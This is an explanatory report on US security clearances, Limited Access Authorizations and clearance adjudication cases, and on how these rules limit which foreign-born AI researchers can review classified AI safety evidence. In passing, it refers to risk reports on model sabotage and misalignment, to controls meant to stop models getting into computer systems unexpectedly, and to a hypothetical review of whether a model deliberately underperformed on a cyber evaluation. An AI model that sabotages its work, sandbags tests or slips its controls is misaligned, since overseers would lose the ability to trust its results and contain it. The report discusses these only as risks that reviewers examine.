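# Foreign-born AI researchers and the supply of experts who can hold US security clearances

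## Why does citizenship matter for reviewing AI safety evidence?

A security clearance is a US government decision that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a stated level. Only US citizens can hold one. A non-citizen can get at most a Limited Access Authorization, which is not a clearance and only permits access to specified material for one project. This rule long had little effect on machine learning, where researchers published much of their work and companies protected the rest with ordinary contracts. It matters more now because frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, have begun to find things in their own tests that the government treats as national security matters.

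Judging such findings takes recent hands-on experience with training, evaluating or interpreting these models. Many people in the US with this experience come from other countries, and only some have become citizens. Noncitizens generally cannot read classified evidence, even if they have the expertise to understand it.

### What outside reviewers examine

An outside reviewer is someone not employed by the developer who judges its safety evidence. Much of that evidence consists of evaluation results, which are scores and transcripts from tests of whether a model can, for example, help someone make a weapon or break into a network. Reviewers may also test the model themselves, often before its release and sometimes in a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. They may look at security measures, such as how the developer protects the model's weights (the numbers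 that make up the trained system) from theft, and at records of incidents in which a model did something its developer did not intend.

How much of this a reviewer can see varies widely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time. A reviewer with "black-box" access can only send prompts and read the answers, while "white-box" access also lets them examine the model's internal workings and retrain it. Outside evaluators usually get something close to black-box access, incomplete technical information, and days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main danger of limited access is a false negative, where the reviewer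 misses a dangerous ability that the model has.

The British institute belongs to a foreign government, so its access clearly did not depend on US citizenship. Most outside review today relies on contracts and confidentiality agreements rather than security clearances. The legal safeguards that Charnock and colleagues list are non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters and agreed rules for the work. A company can also issue accounts that expire automatically, log who opens each file, and provide on-site rooms for reading documents. It can run background checks on reviewers, but these are not security clearances. Because the secrets belong to the company, it can show them to reviewers of any nationality as long as it follows export rules.

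METR, for example, is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do and reviews developers' claims about risk. Some of its reviews cover Anthropic's risk reports, which describe how the company's models could cause catastrophic harm. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, covers chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and "misalignment in high-stakes settings", which roughly means a model acting against its developer's intentions where the damage could be severe.

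METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, using public sources, its own measurements and non-public evidence from Anthropic, including an unpublished version of the report. METR (2026) also reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 risk report, and added an appendix on its review process and the differences between its original and updated reviews. Access to the non-public evidence depended on Anthropic's willingness to share it, not on the reviewers' citizenship, because it was the company's own confidential information. If the government had classified that evidence, METR could have assigned only cleared staff to read it, and could not have published a conclusion that revealed its content.

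### When evidence becomes classified

Under Executive Order 13526, which has governed classification since President Obama signed it in 2009, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The information must also concern a listed subject, such as cryptology (the making and breaking of codes), weapons of mass destruction, or vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure that bear on national security. The most alarming AI test results concern these subjects, such as help with a biological weapon, a working cyberattack, or a weakness in a widely used cipher. Even so, a result that a company produces alone, on its own computers, is generally not classified. Nuclear weapons design is the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts that information no matter who produces it.

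Evidence therefore tends to become classified where the government takes part in the testing. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) helps explain how. It describes a privacy problem that arises between a model's owner and its evaluator when one needs something the other wants to keep private. The problem is "mutual" when this happens in both directions. The more familiar half concerns the developer's weights and training methods. The evaluator may also need to protect its test questions, which can be dangerous in themselves when the subject is, say, cyberattack. If the evaluator is a government agency, it may classify those questions, and an independent expert who wants to check whether the test was any good then needs a clearance, even though nothing the developer made is classified.

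The US government already reviews AI models partly in secret. Under an executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, assesses the cyber abilities of AI models under development. It uses the results to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and Just Security notes that the details of the benchmarking process are classified. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts that some technical detail should be secret but calls for public criteria so that developers can tell whether the review applies to them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says it is unknown who has access to the government's unpublished framework and whether it rules out sharing models with other governments. The review seems to have real consequences for developers. VandeHei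 (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's hidden scrutiny to a secret regulatory regime.

Some evidence is not classified, as far as outsiders know, but is restricted in similar ways. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. According to Anthropic (2026), which published the statement, the two companies reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods. An outside reviewer assessing how dangerous those models are would want this material.

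Classified information has three levels, defined by the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Information about intelligence sources and methods is often further restricted as Sensitive Compartmented Information, which requires separate approval to access. Besides the right clearance, a person must have a need-to-know, meaning that someone authorised to share the information has decided that the person requires it for a particular piece of government work. A nuclear physicist with a Top Secret clearance, for example, has no right to read about the NSA's work on ciphers. People also cannot apply for a clearance themselves to be ready for a future review. A government agency or an already cleared company has to sponsor them for work that requires one.

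### Where demand for cleared reviewers could come from

Three developments in 2026 could raise demand for reviewers with clearances. So far, a clearance requirement has appeared in only one of them, as a proposal.

The nearest deadline is for hiring outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX told the White House that each would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment and keep the models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The pledges are voluntary, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and they set no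 deadline for the auditors to finish.

None of the dated commitments concerns clearances. An auditor could do the whole job under a confidentiality agreement, as METR does, if it involves only the company's own records. But questions about a model's results on the NSA's tests, or its findings about encryption, could involve material that the company is not allowed to show uncleared people. The companies could leave such questions out of the auditor's contract. That would solve the staffing problem but leave a gap in the audit where the risks may be greatest.

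Congress is a slower and less certain source of demand. According to Tech Policy Press, the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would introduce transparency mandates, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. An independent audit does not in itself require a clearance, but auditors or testers would need one if they used classified tests or passed on classified results, which seems likely for work on cyberattacks and weapons. Even without classified material, citizenship could matter if government staff did the testing, since federal civil-service jobs go to US citizens with few exceptions.

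The third development concerns cryptography. The NSA is considering rules that would require clearances for sensitive cryptography work by people in the AI industry, according to two anonymous sources in a Reuters report, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The agency also wants to see any significant code-breaking result first. It has shared its proposals with AI companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. Companies doing sensitive government work often face clearance requirements, but the government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

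The proposed rules are separate from the NSA's earlier request that the labs pause such research. A pause stops the work for everyone, citizen or not, and requires no clearance. Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused the research, Anthropic since October, but VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them did. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI mention neither a pause nor clearances, and they cite with approval the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

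If the NSA imposes the rule, it will affect the labs' own researchers first. One source in Geo News said that some non-American cryptographers could be barred from reading their own work once it is classified. Companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve key research for American staff. The proposals, as reported, are about people in the AI industry and do not mention outside reviewers. Reviewers would presumably face the same barrier, since it would make little sense to bar a discovery's author from a file and then open it to an uncleared auditor.

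### Who can hold a clearance

Clearance rules separate citizens from everyone else. Export rules, which control the spread of sensitive technology, instead single out "foreign persons", meaning anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident (a green card holder), apart from a few protected groups such as refugees. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign person in its California office, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, a "deemed export", and the company may need a licence. Export rules can therefore limit what a reviewer sees even when nothing is classified. The government has already used them on AI, in a June 2026 order that the Brennan Center describes as a ban on foreigners using an Anthropic model.

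| Legal status | May hold a security clearance? | Foreign person under export rules? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visa holder (student or temporary worker) | No | Yes, outside the protected groups |
| Permanent resident | No | Generally no |
| Naturalized citizen | Yes, if the government approves | No |
| US-born citizen | Yes, if the government approves | No |

Companies can usually share export-controlled technology with green card holders as they would with citizens. A green card holder may therefore know a model's most sensitive internals in detail but still be ineligible for the clearance needed to read a classified assessment of that model.

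The table has no row for "foreign-born" because place of birth does not determine whether a person can hold a clearance. A foreign-born researcher who grew up in India or China and later naturalized may hold a Top Secret clearance if the government approves, but a Canadian colleague on a work visa cannot. Surveys of the AI workforce often report where people were born or took their first degree, since those facts are easier to find than citizenship. Treating such a figure as the share of researchers barred from clearances overstates that share, because the figure includes people who have become citizens.

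## Can a non-citizen see US classified information?

A US agency can sometimes let a non-citizen read specified classified material, normally no higher than Secret, for one project by granting a Limited Access Authorization (LAA). The agency must find that no suitable US citizen is available and that the government could release the material to the person's own country. Because of the second condition, a Canadian AI researcher could qualify in limited cases, but a Chinese citizen has practically no chance, even with a green card.

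### The citizenship rule and its exception

Only US citizens are eligible for access to classified information under section 3.1 of Executive Order 12968, printed in the Federal Register as *Access to Classified Information* (1995). President Clinton issued the order in August 1995, and agencies still apply it. Citizens must first pass an investigation, which must show qualities such as loyalty, sound judgment and "freedom from conflicting allegiances". Officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

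The order covers "employees", which it defines to include an agency's consultants and the staff of its contractors and grantees. An outside reviewer can therefore meet this definition while working for an agency or one of its contractors. An auditor whose only client is an AI company with no government contract falls outside it, regardless of citizenship.

Section 2.6 contains the exception for non-citizens. An agency may grant limited access if all of these conditions hold:

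- There are compelling reasons for the access, and it furthers the agency's mission.
- The person has special expertise.
- The access is for a specific program, project, contract, licence, certificate or grant that requires it.
- The information is at no higher level than the US government has determined it may release to the country of which the person is currently a citizen.
- Investigators can properly examine the previous ten years of the person's life.

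If doubts remain, officials must investigate further by lawful means. Nobody has a right to this access, since the agency can refuse it even when an applicant meets every condition.

The ten-year condition concerns whether US investigators can check a person's history, regardless of what that history contains. If someone moved to the US from Toronto four years ago, investigators would need to check the six years before that in Canada, where the authorities will probably answer their questions. Six years in Beijing would be much harder to check, even if the person only studied mathematics there.

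Under the second paragraph of section 2.6, the head of an agency, or the senior official in charge of its clearance program, may make exceptions to these conditions to further "substantial national security interests". The ceiling at Secret comes from lower-level rules, not section 2.6 itself, so the government could change it without a new executive order.

### Stricter rules for contractors

Many outside reviewers would come under the rules for companies and other organisations that handle classified information for the government. These rules are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Contractors must make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require classified access. Section 117.10(k) allows an LAA in "rare circumstances", on tougher terms than the executive order. The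 person must have "unique or unusual skills or expertise" that are urgently needed for a specific government contract, and no cleared or clearable US citizen can be readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency must also approve the request.

The condition about available citizens could be hard to meet in AI. A "clearable" citizen holds no clearance but could plausibly get one, so an agency cannot turn to a non-citizen merely because the cleared experts are busy. A contractor also cannot justify using a non-citizen who would do the review better if a citizen could do it adequately. A non-citizen probably has the best chance with a narrowly defined job, such as checking a result that depends on an interpretability method (a technique for studying a model's internal workings) that only a handful of people have used. Officials have some discretion over what "readily available"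 means.

Before any of its staff can open a classified file, the reviewer's employer must also obtain a facility clearance, which is a government decision that the organisation itself may have access. An agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the organisation for this clearance. The organisation must also be organised under US law, be located in the US, and appoint US citizens to run its security and its insider threat program. A non-profit evaluator such as METR would have to meet these requirements even if everyone it assigned to the review were American.

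There are two ways around the facility clearance, and both have drawbacks. One is for an AI company that already holds a facility clearance to take on the reviewer as a consultant. The company would then treat the reviewer as its own employee for security purposes, which is awkward because the reviewer's job is to judge the company's evidence.

An agency could instead hire the reviewer as its own consultant. Section 117.10 does not cover an agency's consultants, so the agency would follow its own procedures under the executive order. This may be the most flexible route for a non-citizen, because the agency head can make exceptions.

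Departments have their own limits, however. A Defense Department security checklist of June 2026, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2026), prohibits LAAs for Top Secret information. That affects AI reviews because the NSA, which runs the government's classified tests of models' cyber abilities, is part of the Defense Department. The checklist also excludes people who represent a foreign government, so an employee of the UK's AI Security Institute could not use an LAA to review a model on the institute's behalf. The British and American governments would have to arrange that access between themselves.

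### How an application works

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) vets people who work for defence contractors and handles their LAA applications. According to DCSA's *Limited Access Authorizations (LAA) for Non-U.S. Citizens*, a contractor must get permission to disclose the information before it applies, because an LAA does not count as an export authorisation. This permission can be either a written decision from an authorised disclosure official or an export licence approved by the State Department.

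The application form is the Department of Defense's DD Form 3134, *Limited Access Authorization for Aliens and Foreign Nationals* (2021). The requester must give a "compelling reason for not employing a cleared or clearable U.S. citizen" and describe the applicant's unusual skills. The requester must also identify the government contract, state where the classified material is, explain how the organisation will control the applicant's access to secure areas and sensitive information, and provide a plan to reassess the applicant's trustworthiness every year. For an AI review, the requester would have to explain to a security official why, say, experience with one family of interpretability methods is rare enough to justify the exception.

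The official responsible for the contract endorses the form. The contractor sends it to DCSA with proof of the applicant's citizenship, the disclosure decision or export licence, and a security clearance certificate from the applicant's own government if there is one. DCSA also needs the approved technology control plan, which contains the company's written rules on which foreign persons may access which controlled technology and how it screens and logs them. An AI company's plan would presumably have to cover model weights and internal code as well as documents, since a reviewer may need to run the model to check a result.

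If DCSA approves the application, the contractor's security officer starts the background investigation. The applicant fills in Standard Form 86, the same long questionnaire citizens complete for a clearance, and may need to submit extra forms for countries where they have lived in the past ten years. The investigation is a Tier 5, the level the government uses for citizens seeking Top Secret clearance, even though an LAA gives access only up to Secret.

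A non-citizen also has to wait for the investigation to finish. A citizen with no adverse information on record can get temporary eligibility in the meantime, generally for up to a year, but a non-citizen cannot under the contractor rules. The procedure has no fast track for non-citizens, even though they must have skills that the government urgently needs.

An approved non-citizen gets supervised access. Another Defense Department checklist item on STIG Viewer (2026) requires a cleared US citizen to keep continuous control of the places that hold the classified material, and it allows the person with the LAA to use department computer systems only for the information that the authorisation covers. DCSA treats any access beyond that scope as a compromise of classified information. This could hamper a safety review, because a reviewer who finds one strange transcript often asks to see more.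 The reviewer could follow up only within the approved material, or wait while someone sought wider approval.

DCSA cancels the authorisation when the project ends. A reviewer who wanted to examine the developer's next model would probably need a new authorisation, unless the original project covered that model too.

It is hard to say how long this process takes. *Guidance for Employing Foreign Citizen Scientists and Engineers at Department of Defense* (Balakrishnan, Howieson and Lee, 2013) reported one case that took about 18 months, most likely because of the background investigation. At that pace, an application filed in December 2026 would finish in June 2028, but the case is more than a decade old and the government has since replaced that type of investigation. Pre-release reviews usually last only days, so an LAA would be of little use for them unless the reviewer already had one that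 covered the work.

### How many people have one

There appears to be no official public figure for how many LAAs are in force or how many the government issues each year. But under the rules that Balakrishnan and colleagues described in 2013, defence organisations had to report after each fiscal year on every LAA in effect, including the holder's citizenship, the level of access and the compelling reasons for granting it. The Defense Department could therefore have produced an exact count then, and probably still can.

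The evidence that LAAs are rare is indirect and mostly old. The Naval Research Laboratory had used special authority to hire 17 non-citizen scientists since 2003, and none of them had an LAA. They included two astrophysicists and an oceanographer with unusual combinations of skills. For at least some of them, the laboratory had looked for a citizen to hire instead and had not found one. They seem to be the kind of people the exception is for. But the laboratory had never tried the LAA process, and in 2013 it was only considering a pilot case. Its experience therefore suggests that employers avoided the process, but it provides little evidence of how often officials turned applicants down.

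The laboratory's main difficulty with foreign hires was long security reviews, even for those who would see nothing classified. One review took five years. An employer with that experience might well keep a foreign scientist on unclassified work until they became a citizen, and this is what happened in practice.

The Department of Energy has also described such access as rare. Its *DOE Security Clearance Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, archived in 2004, describes the few non-citizens with access as "generally world-class scientists". They worked on vital missions for which the department could find no qualified citizen, using information that it could release to their countries under an agreement or treaty. Many frontier AI researchers might meet the "world-class" standard, but access also depended on the mission and on an agreement or treaty with the researcher's country.

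### What an LAA cannot reach

Even a successful applicant cannot see everything marked Secret. Under section 117.10(k) of the Code of Federal Regulations, a contractor's LAA is not valid for:

- Top Secret information;
- Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data, the legal categories for nuclear weapons information;
- information that a US disclosure official has not found releasable to the person's country of citizenship;
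- communications security information, which concerns how the government protects its own communications, including its codes;
- intelligence information;
- NATO information, with an exception for citizens of NATO countries working on a specific NATO contract;
- information whose disclosure to foreigners the government has prohibited in whole or in part;
- information that another government gave the US in confidence;
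- classified information that another government supplied.

These exclusions cover much of the AI evidence that the government is most likely to classify. The NSA is an intelligence agency, so its assessments of models' cyber abilities could count as intelligence information, which non-citizens could not see even if it were classified only as Secret. The same could apply to details of the weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026, if the government classified them. A test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon would probably involve Restricted Data.

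A non-citizen with an LAA could still take part in a Secret evaluation of an AI model, on a subject such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, if an agency outside the intelligence community ran it using only American information. Such evaluations may well happen. But the non-citizen might see only part of the evidence about the model's dangers if the developer or the government relied on NSA results for the rest.

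### Q and L authorizations

Nuclear information has its own system of access, in which the Energy Department grants Q and L authorizations. These work like clearances but also cover Restricted Data. The department's order *Personnel Security* (2022, last amended in October 2024) limits security clearances to US citizens aged 18 or over, and the department's definition of a clearance includes eligibility for nuclear information and materials.

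An L clearance allows access to Restricted Data at the Confidential level and to ordinary national security information up to Secret. A Q clearance also allows access to Restricted Data at higher levels and to everything a Top Secret clearance covers. A Top Secret clearance does not include a Q or an L, so an American AI researcher with a Top Secret clearance from defence work would need further authorization to read a Secret evaluation that contained nuclear weapons design data.

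The Energy Department has its own LAA for non-citizens, with conditions close to those for defence contractors. The person must have unique or unusual skills urgently needed for a specific departmental mission, and there must be no qualified and eligible citizen available. The department's security director must consult its lawyers on what the government may release to the person's country. This LAA is a possible route for work outside the Defense Department, but the releasability test still applies.

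### Two researchers, one Secret evaluation

Suppose an agency outside the intelligence community has tested whether a new AI model can carry out cyberattacks, and has classified the results Secret. The model did worse than expected. A cleared non-profit has a government contract to check whether the model deliberately underperformed, and it wants two of its interpretability researchers to investigate. One is a Canadian citizen and the other is a Chinese citizen. Both work for the non-profit in California and moved there from their home countries six years ago.

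| Stage | Canadian researcher | Chinese researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specific contract and cleared employer | Passes | Passes |
| No US citizen readily available | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Type of information | Passes if none of it is in an excluded category | Same |
| Release to country of citizenship | Possible, if a disclosure official agrees | Almost certainly stops here |
| Last ten years open to investigation | Probably passes | Doubtful for the four years in China |
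| Likely result | Supervised access for this project, or refusal | No access |

Whether the Canadian can see the evaluation depends largely on how the agency has classified it. The US shares a lot of Secret information with Canada, a close military and intelligence ally, but a disclosure official must still approve the release of this particular material. If the agency has marked it "NOFORN", meaning that no foreign national may see it, the application ends there. A Canadian security clearance might help, since DCSA accepts a foreign clearance certificate as part of the application, but it would not replace the American investigation. A NATO clearance would not replace it either, because it covers NATO's information, not a US agency's.

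The non-profit also has to show why it needs this Canadian. The request should be refused if an American interpretability researcher is available and could get a clearance. The argument is stronger if the Canadian developed the method the agency used, or is one of the few people who have found hidden behaviour in similar models. Even then, the researcher may have to wait more than a year. If the NSA had run the test, the application would probably fail because the results would be intelligence information.

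The Chinese researcher, with the same skills, would almost certainly fail before the application reached DCSA, because the contractor first needs a disclosure decision or an export licence. A US official is very unlikely to decide that a Secret assessment of a cyberattack tool may go to China, and the State Department has a policy of denying licences for defence exports there. The researcher's four years in China would be another obstacle, but the case would probably end before anyone investigated them.

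A green card would not change this. It would ease the export rules, but the disclosure decision depends on current citizenship, which would still be Chinese.

Changing citizenship can help, even if the new citizenship is not American. If the researcher had become a Canadian citizen and given up Chinese citizenship before moving to California, officials would consider whether the information could be released to Canada, not China. Investigators could still ask about time in China, and officials could still refuse, but the application would no longer fail automatically on releasability.

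In principle, the agency could also hire the Chinese researcher directly if its head made an exception under section 2.6. The agency would then be showing a Chinese citizen information that the US would not show China, for the sake of a "substantial" national security interest. An agency head might conceivably do this for a defector with unique knowledge, but it seems very unlikely for a model review that an American could also do, even if less well.

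Becoming a US citizen is the surer route, but it can take many years. A green card holder generally has to wait five years to apply for citizenship, or three if married to a citizen, and getting the green card can take even longer. In 2013, Balakrishnan and colleagues estimated that students from some countries could need more than 20 years to get from a US degree to citizenship through one common visa category, where Chinese and Indian applicants faced long queues. A naturalized researcher would no longer need an LAA and could be considered for a full clearance, though family and other ties abroad could still count against them.

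## What happens when a naturalized or dual citizen applies for a clearance?

Naturalized citizens can hold a clearance, but officials must first decide that their ties abroad do not make access too risky. In the recent decisions described below, judges cleared applicants with close family in India and refused applicants with close family in China or Russia, even those who had excellent work records and had settled in the US for good. Dual citizenship was a much smaller obstacle.

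The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), better known as Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), set the criteria for the whole executive branch. The Department of Energy uses the same standards for nuclear information. Most of the thirteen guidelines, lettered A to M, concern matters that can affect any applicant, such as debt, drugs and dishonesty. Guidelines A, B and C deal with allegiance, foreign influence and foreign preference.

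Officials weigh everything they know about the "whole person". They may grant a clearance only if doing so is clearly consistent with US interests, and doubt counts against the applicant under every guideline. Officials can refuse applicants because their parents live in China, but not because the applicants were born there, since the directive bars discrimination by national origin.

If DCSA, the agency that vets contractors' staff, finds a problem, it sends the applicant a "statement of reasons". The applicant can then take the case to an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA). The government needs only "substantial evidence" of a concern. Jones's *DOHA Hearings* quotes a judge who defines this as "more than a scintilla but less than a preponderance". The applicant must then show that the concern is not serious enough to justify refusal. Either side can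 appeal. DOHA publishes the decisions without applicants' names.

### The three guidelines

Guideline A covers support for espionage, sabotage, treason, terrorism or sedition against the US, and association or sympathy with people involved in them. It also covers association with people who use force or illegal means to overthrow the government, obstruct officials or take away others' constitutional rights. Applicants can respond that they did not know a group's unlawful aims and left when they learned of them, or that they were doing lawful humanitarian work. They can also argue that their involvement was brief and came from curiosity or academic interest, or that it happened too long ago to matter. Guideline A did not determine the outcome of any of the 2025 and 2026 decisions below.

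Guideline B, on foreign influence, causes most of the difficulty. These conditions can disqualify an applicant:

- contact with a relative, friend or professional associate who is a foreign citizen or lives abroad, if it creates a "heightened risk" of pressure or exploitation;
- connections that might make the applicant want to help a foreign person, group or country by passing on protected information or technology;
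- failure to report a foreign association when the rules require it;
- counterintelligence information suggesting that the applicant's access may be too risky;
- sharing a home with someone, of any citizenship, if this creates a heightened risk;
- substantial business, financial or property interests abroad;
- unauthorised association with a foreign intelligence agent;
- signs that people from another country are trying to make the applicant more vulnerable;
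- conduct that exposes the applicant to foreign pressure, especially while abroad.

Applicants can overcome these concerns by showing that, given the country and what their relatives do there, they are unlikely ever to have to choose between those relatives and the US. Or they can show that their foreign ties are minimal, or that their ties to the US are so "deep and longstanding" that they would put the US first. It also helps if contact with people abroad is casual and rare, if an agency approved it, if the applicant reported it promptly, or if foreign property is too small or routine to give anyone leverage.

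The "heightened risk" test is easy for the government to meet. DOHA's chief judge calls it a relatively low standard in *ISCR Case No. 25-00284* (Blazewick 2025). The risk only has to be greater than the normal risk of having a relative under a foreign government. In that case, relatives and property in India, together with terrorism and human rights problems there, were enough. The main dispute is usually whether the applicant can overcome the concern.

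Guideline C asks whether an applicant prefers another country to the US. The disqualifying conditions include:

- applying for or acquiring another citizenship;
- hiding a foreign passport or identity card from security officials who require disclosure;
- failing to use a US passport to enter or leave the US;
- taking a job or office in a foreign government or military, or serving foreign interests against those of the US;
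- using foreign citizenship to protect financial interests abroad in violation of US law;
- trying to give up US citizenship.

An applicant can respond that their foreign citizenship comes only from birth or parentage, that it does not conflict with US security, or that the other country poses little risk. It also helps if they used their rights as a foreign citizen before becoming a US citizen, if US law authorised their foreign service, if an agency head approved the activity, or if they are willing to renounce a citizenship that conflicts with US interests.

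### Dual citizens and foreign passports

Dual citizenship does not in itself disqualify an applicant. Applying for a foreign citizenship or using its rights is not disqualifying either, unless doing so conflicts with US interests or the applicant tries to hide something. SEAD 4 contains no general requirement to renounce a second citizenship or surrender a foreign passport. Dual citizens must disclose foreign passports when asked and use their US passport when entering or leaving the US.

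The rules used to be stricter. When SEAD 4 replaced the 2005 guidelines, the only major change was to guideline C, according to ClearanceJobs' *new dual citizenship guideline security clearance eligibility* (2017).

Recent cases fit the more relaxed rule. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00962* (Harvey, 2026), the applicant was an electrical engineer with American, Israeli and Russian citizenship. He had served in the Israeli army and renewed his Israeli passport after becoming an American citizen. The judge found that he had overcome the foreign preference concern, but refused the clearance under guideline B. His parents lived in Israel, and his wife's parents lived in Russia and depended mainly on money from the Russian government.

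Another engineer renewed his Russian passport in 2024, two years after becoming a US citizen, so he could travel quickly if his mother fell ill. The government did not charge him under guideline C, but he still lost under guideline B (Harvey, 2026, *ISCR Case No. 25-00963*). The allegations concerned his mother, six siblings and other relatives in Russia, a share in a flat there, and money he had sent his mother.

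Dual Chinese or Indian citizenship rarely comes up under Guideline C, because both countries end a person's citizenship when that person acquires another. The guideline matters more for AI researchers from countries such as Spain, Israel and Russia.

### Parents in China

The hardest case is probably a researcher whose parents still live in China. *ISCR Case No. 25-01093* (Harvey, July 2026) concerns a research engineer in materials and mechanical engineering. He had published dozens of papers and reviewed for several journals, as many AI researchers do. He came to the US as a student in 2006, earned a doctorate there, and became a citizen in 2022. His wife and three daughters were American. He had no property or bank account in China, and his manager called him one of the company's top employees.

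But his parents lived in China. He contacted them once or twice a week, and they discussed health, food and family. His mother had retired from the front desk of a local hospital. His father had been a clerk at a government agency until a disability forced him to retire, and he later had a stroke.

This was enough for Harvey to refuse. China could, for example, put pressure on the son by stopping his parents' pension or other benefits. The judge cited a long line of appeal decisions under which an applicant with relatives in a hostile country has a "very heavy burden" of persuasion. Being loyal and honest does not meet that burden, since even a person of the highest character might be tempted to protect their parents. Two of those decisions overturned clearances, one for an applicant with relatives in Hong Kong and the other for an applicant with ties to Russia.

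Calling home less often does not solve the problem. The appeal board treats contact every two or three months as frequent, and it gives little weight when applicants cut back to improve their chances of a clearance. Moving relatives to the US can help. The engineer's parents-in-law were also Chinese citizens, but they had become US permanent residents and lived with his wife, and the judge found that they were no longer a concern.

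Judges can also refuse applicants "public trust" positions, which involve sensitive but unclassified information. In a case that the Department of Defense (2011) published, a judge refused one to a China-born senior software engineer who had a doctorate in computer science and had worked for the same defence contractor since 1998.

### Family and property in India

Applicants with family in India have a much better chance. Blazewick granted a clearance to a man who had lived in the US for almost 30 years and had relatives, two homes and two small bank accounts in India. He sent his mother-in-law about $100 a month. He had no lawyer, asked for a decision without a hearing, and submitted nothing in response to the government's file. The engineer with parents in China was denied a clearance despite having a lawyer, several witnesses and 15 exhibits.

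Applicants don't need to have been citizens for long either. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00268* (Hyams, 2026), the applicant became a US citizen in June 2024 and applied for a clearance the next month. His parents lived in India, and he and his wife owned property there worth about $375,000. The judge granted the clearance. The applicant had lived in the US for two decades and had about $5 million in assets there, none of his relatives had worked for the Indian government, and India was a democracy and a US defence partner.

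Indian ties can still lead to refusal. On a January 2014 application, Harvey refused a clearance to a man who sent his parents money and whose father drew an Indian government pension. The man's Indian property was worth $150,000, less than half as much as in the Hyams case, but his US property was worth only $175,000. The value of foreign property relative to US assets seems to matter more than its value alone, though different judges decided these cases years apart.

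### Chinese business partners and foreign advisory boards

Of these cases, *ISCR Case No. 25-00122* (Hale, 2026) is the closest to a typical AI career. It concerns a Spanish-born electronics professor at a leading US university. He had founded two American companies with former doctoral students from China and had visited China two or three times for scientific conferences. He also had links to several Spanish companies and research bodies, some funded by Spain's government, and kept his Spanish passport.

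The government raised concerns under guidelines B, C and L, the last of which covers outside activities such as foreign board memberships. The professor won on all three. He had told his university about his outside work and disclosed it in his application. One former student had left the first company, and the other had cut the professor's role in the second. The professor resigned from two Spanish boards on April 1, 2026, 13 days after his hearing, and the judge counted this in his favour.

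Hale distinguished the case from one in which the applicant had family in a high-risk country. A researcher can remove much of the concern by leaving a board or selling shares, even late in the process, but has no comparable way to end a family tie to a parent in Beijing.

### How often applicants fail, and how long they wait

The overall refusal rate appears to be very low. *All posts by Ashley Jones* reports that the Defense Department's adjudication facility closed 836,461 cases in fiscal 2021 and recorded 1,810 denials or revocations, about 0.2% of the total.

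This number is five years old and does not measure a new applicant's chance of failing. It combines denials of new clearances with revocations of existing ones, and it leaves out people who gave up before a decision or whose employers never sponsored them. It also mixes people with no foreign ties, who face little risk under Guideline B, with people whose parents live in China.

The dates in individual decisions show how long a contested case can take:

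| Decision | Main foreign ties | Outcome | Months from application to statement of reasons | Months from application to decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blazewick | India | Granted | 9 | 18 |
| Harvey | China | Denied | 10 | 19 |
| Hyams | India | Granted | 9 | 21 |
| Harvey | Russia | Denied | 17 | 23 |
| Harvey | Israel and Russia | Denied | 17 | 25 |
| Hale | Spain, and business partners from China | Granted | 24 | 35 |

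The shortest of these cases took a year and a half, and the professor waited almost three years. All six applicants had received a statement of reasons, so most people probably get an answer sooner. But a naturalized AI researcher with close family abroad could easily end up in this slower group.

The hearing stage alone can take most of a year. A software engineer whom Jones describes was refused a clearance 266 days after the statement of reasons. That period included 43 days when a government shutdown kept DOHA's judges from working. DOHA does not publish an average time for this stage.

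### Do foreign-born applicants fare worse?

Guideline B, which concerns foreign ties, probably affects naturalized and dual citizens more on average because they are more likely to have such ties. Henderson (2019), writing for applicants, says that it particularly affects naturalized citizens and people whose parents immigrated. This is a practitioner's observation, and Henderson gives no numbers for it.

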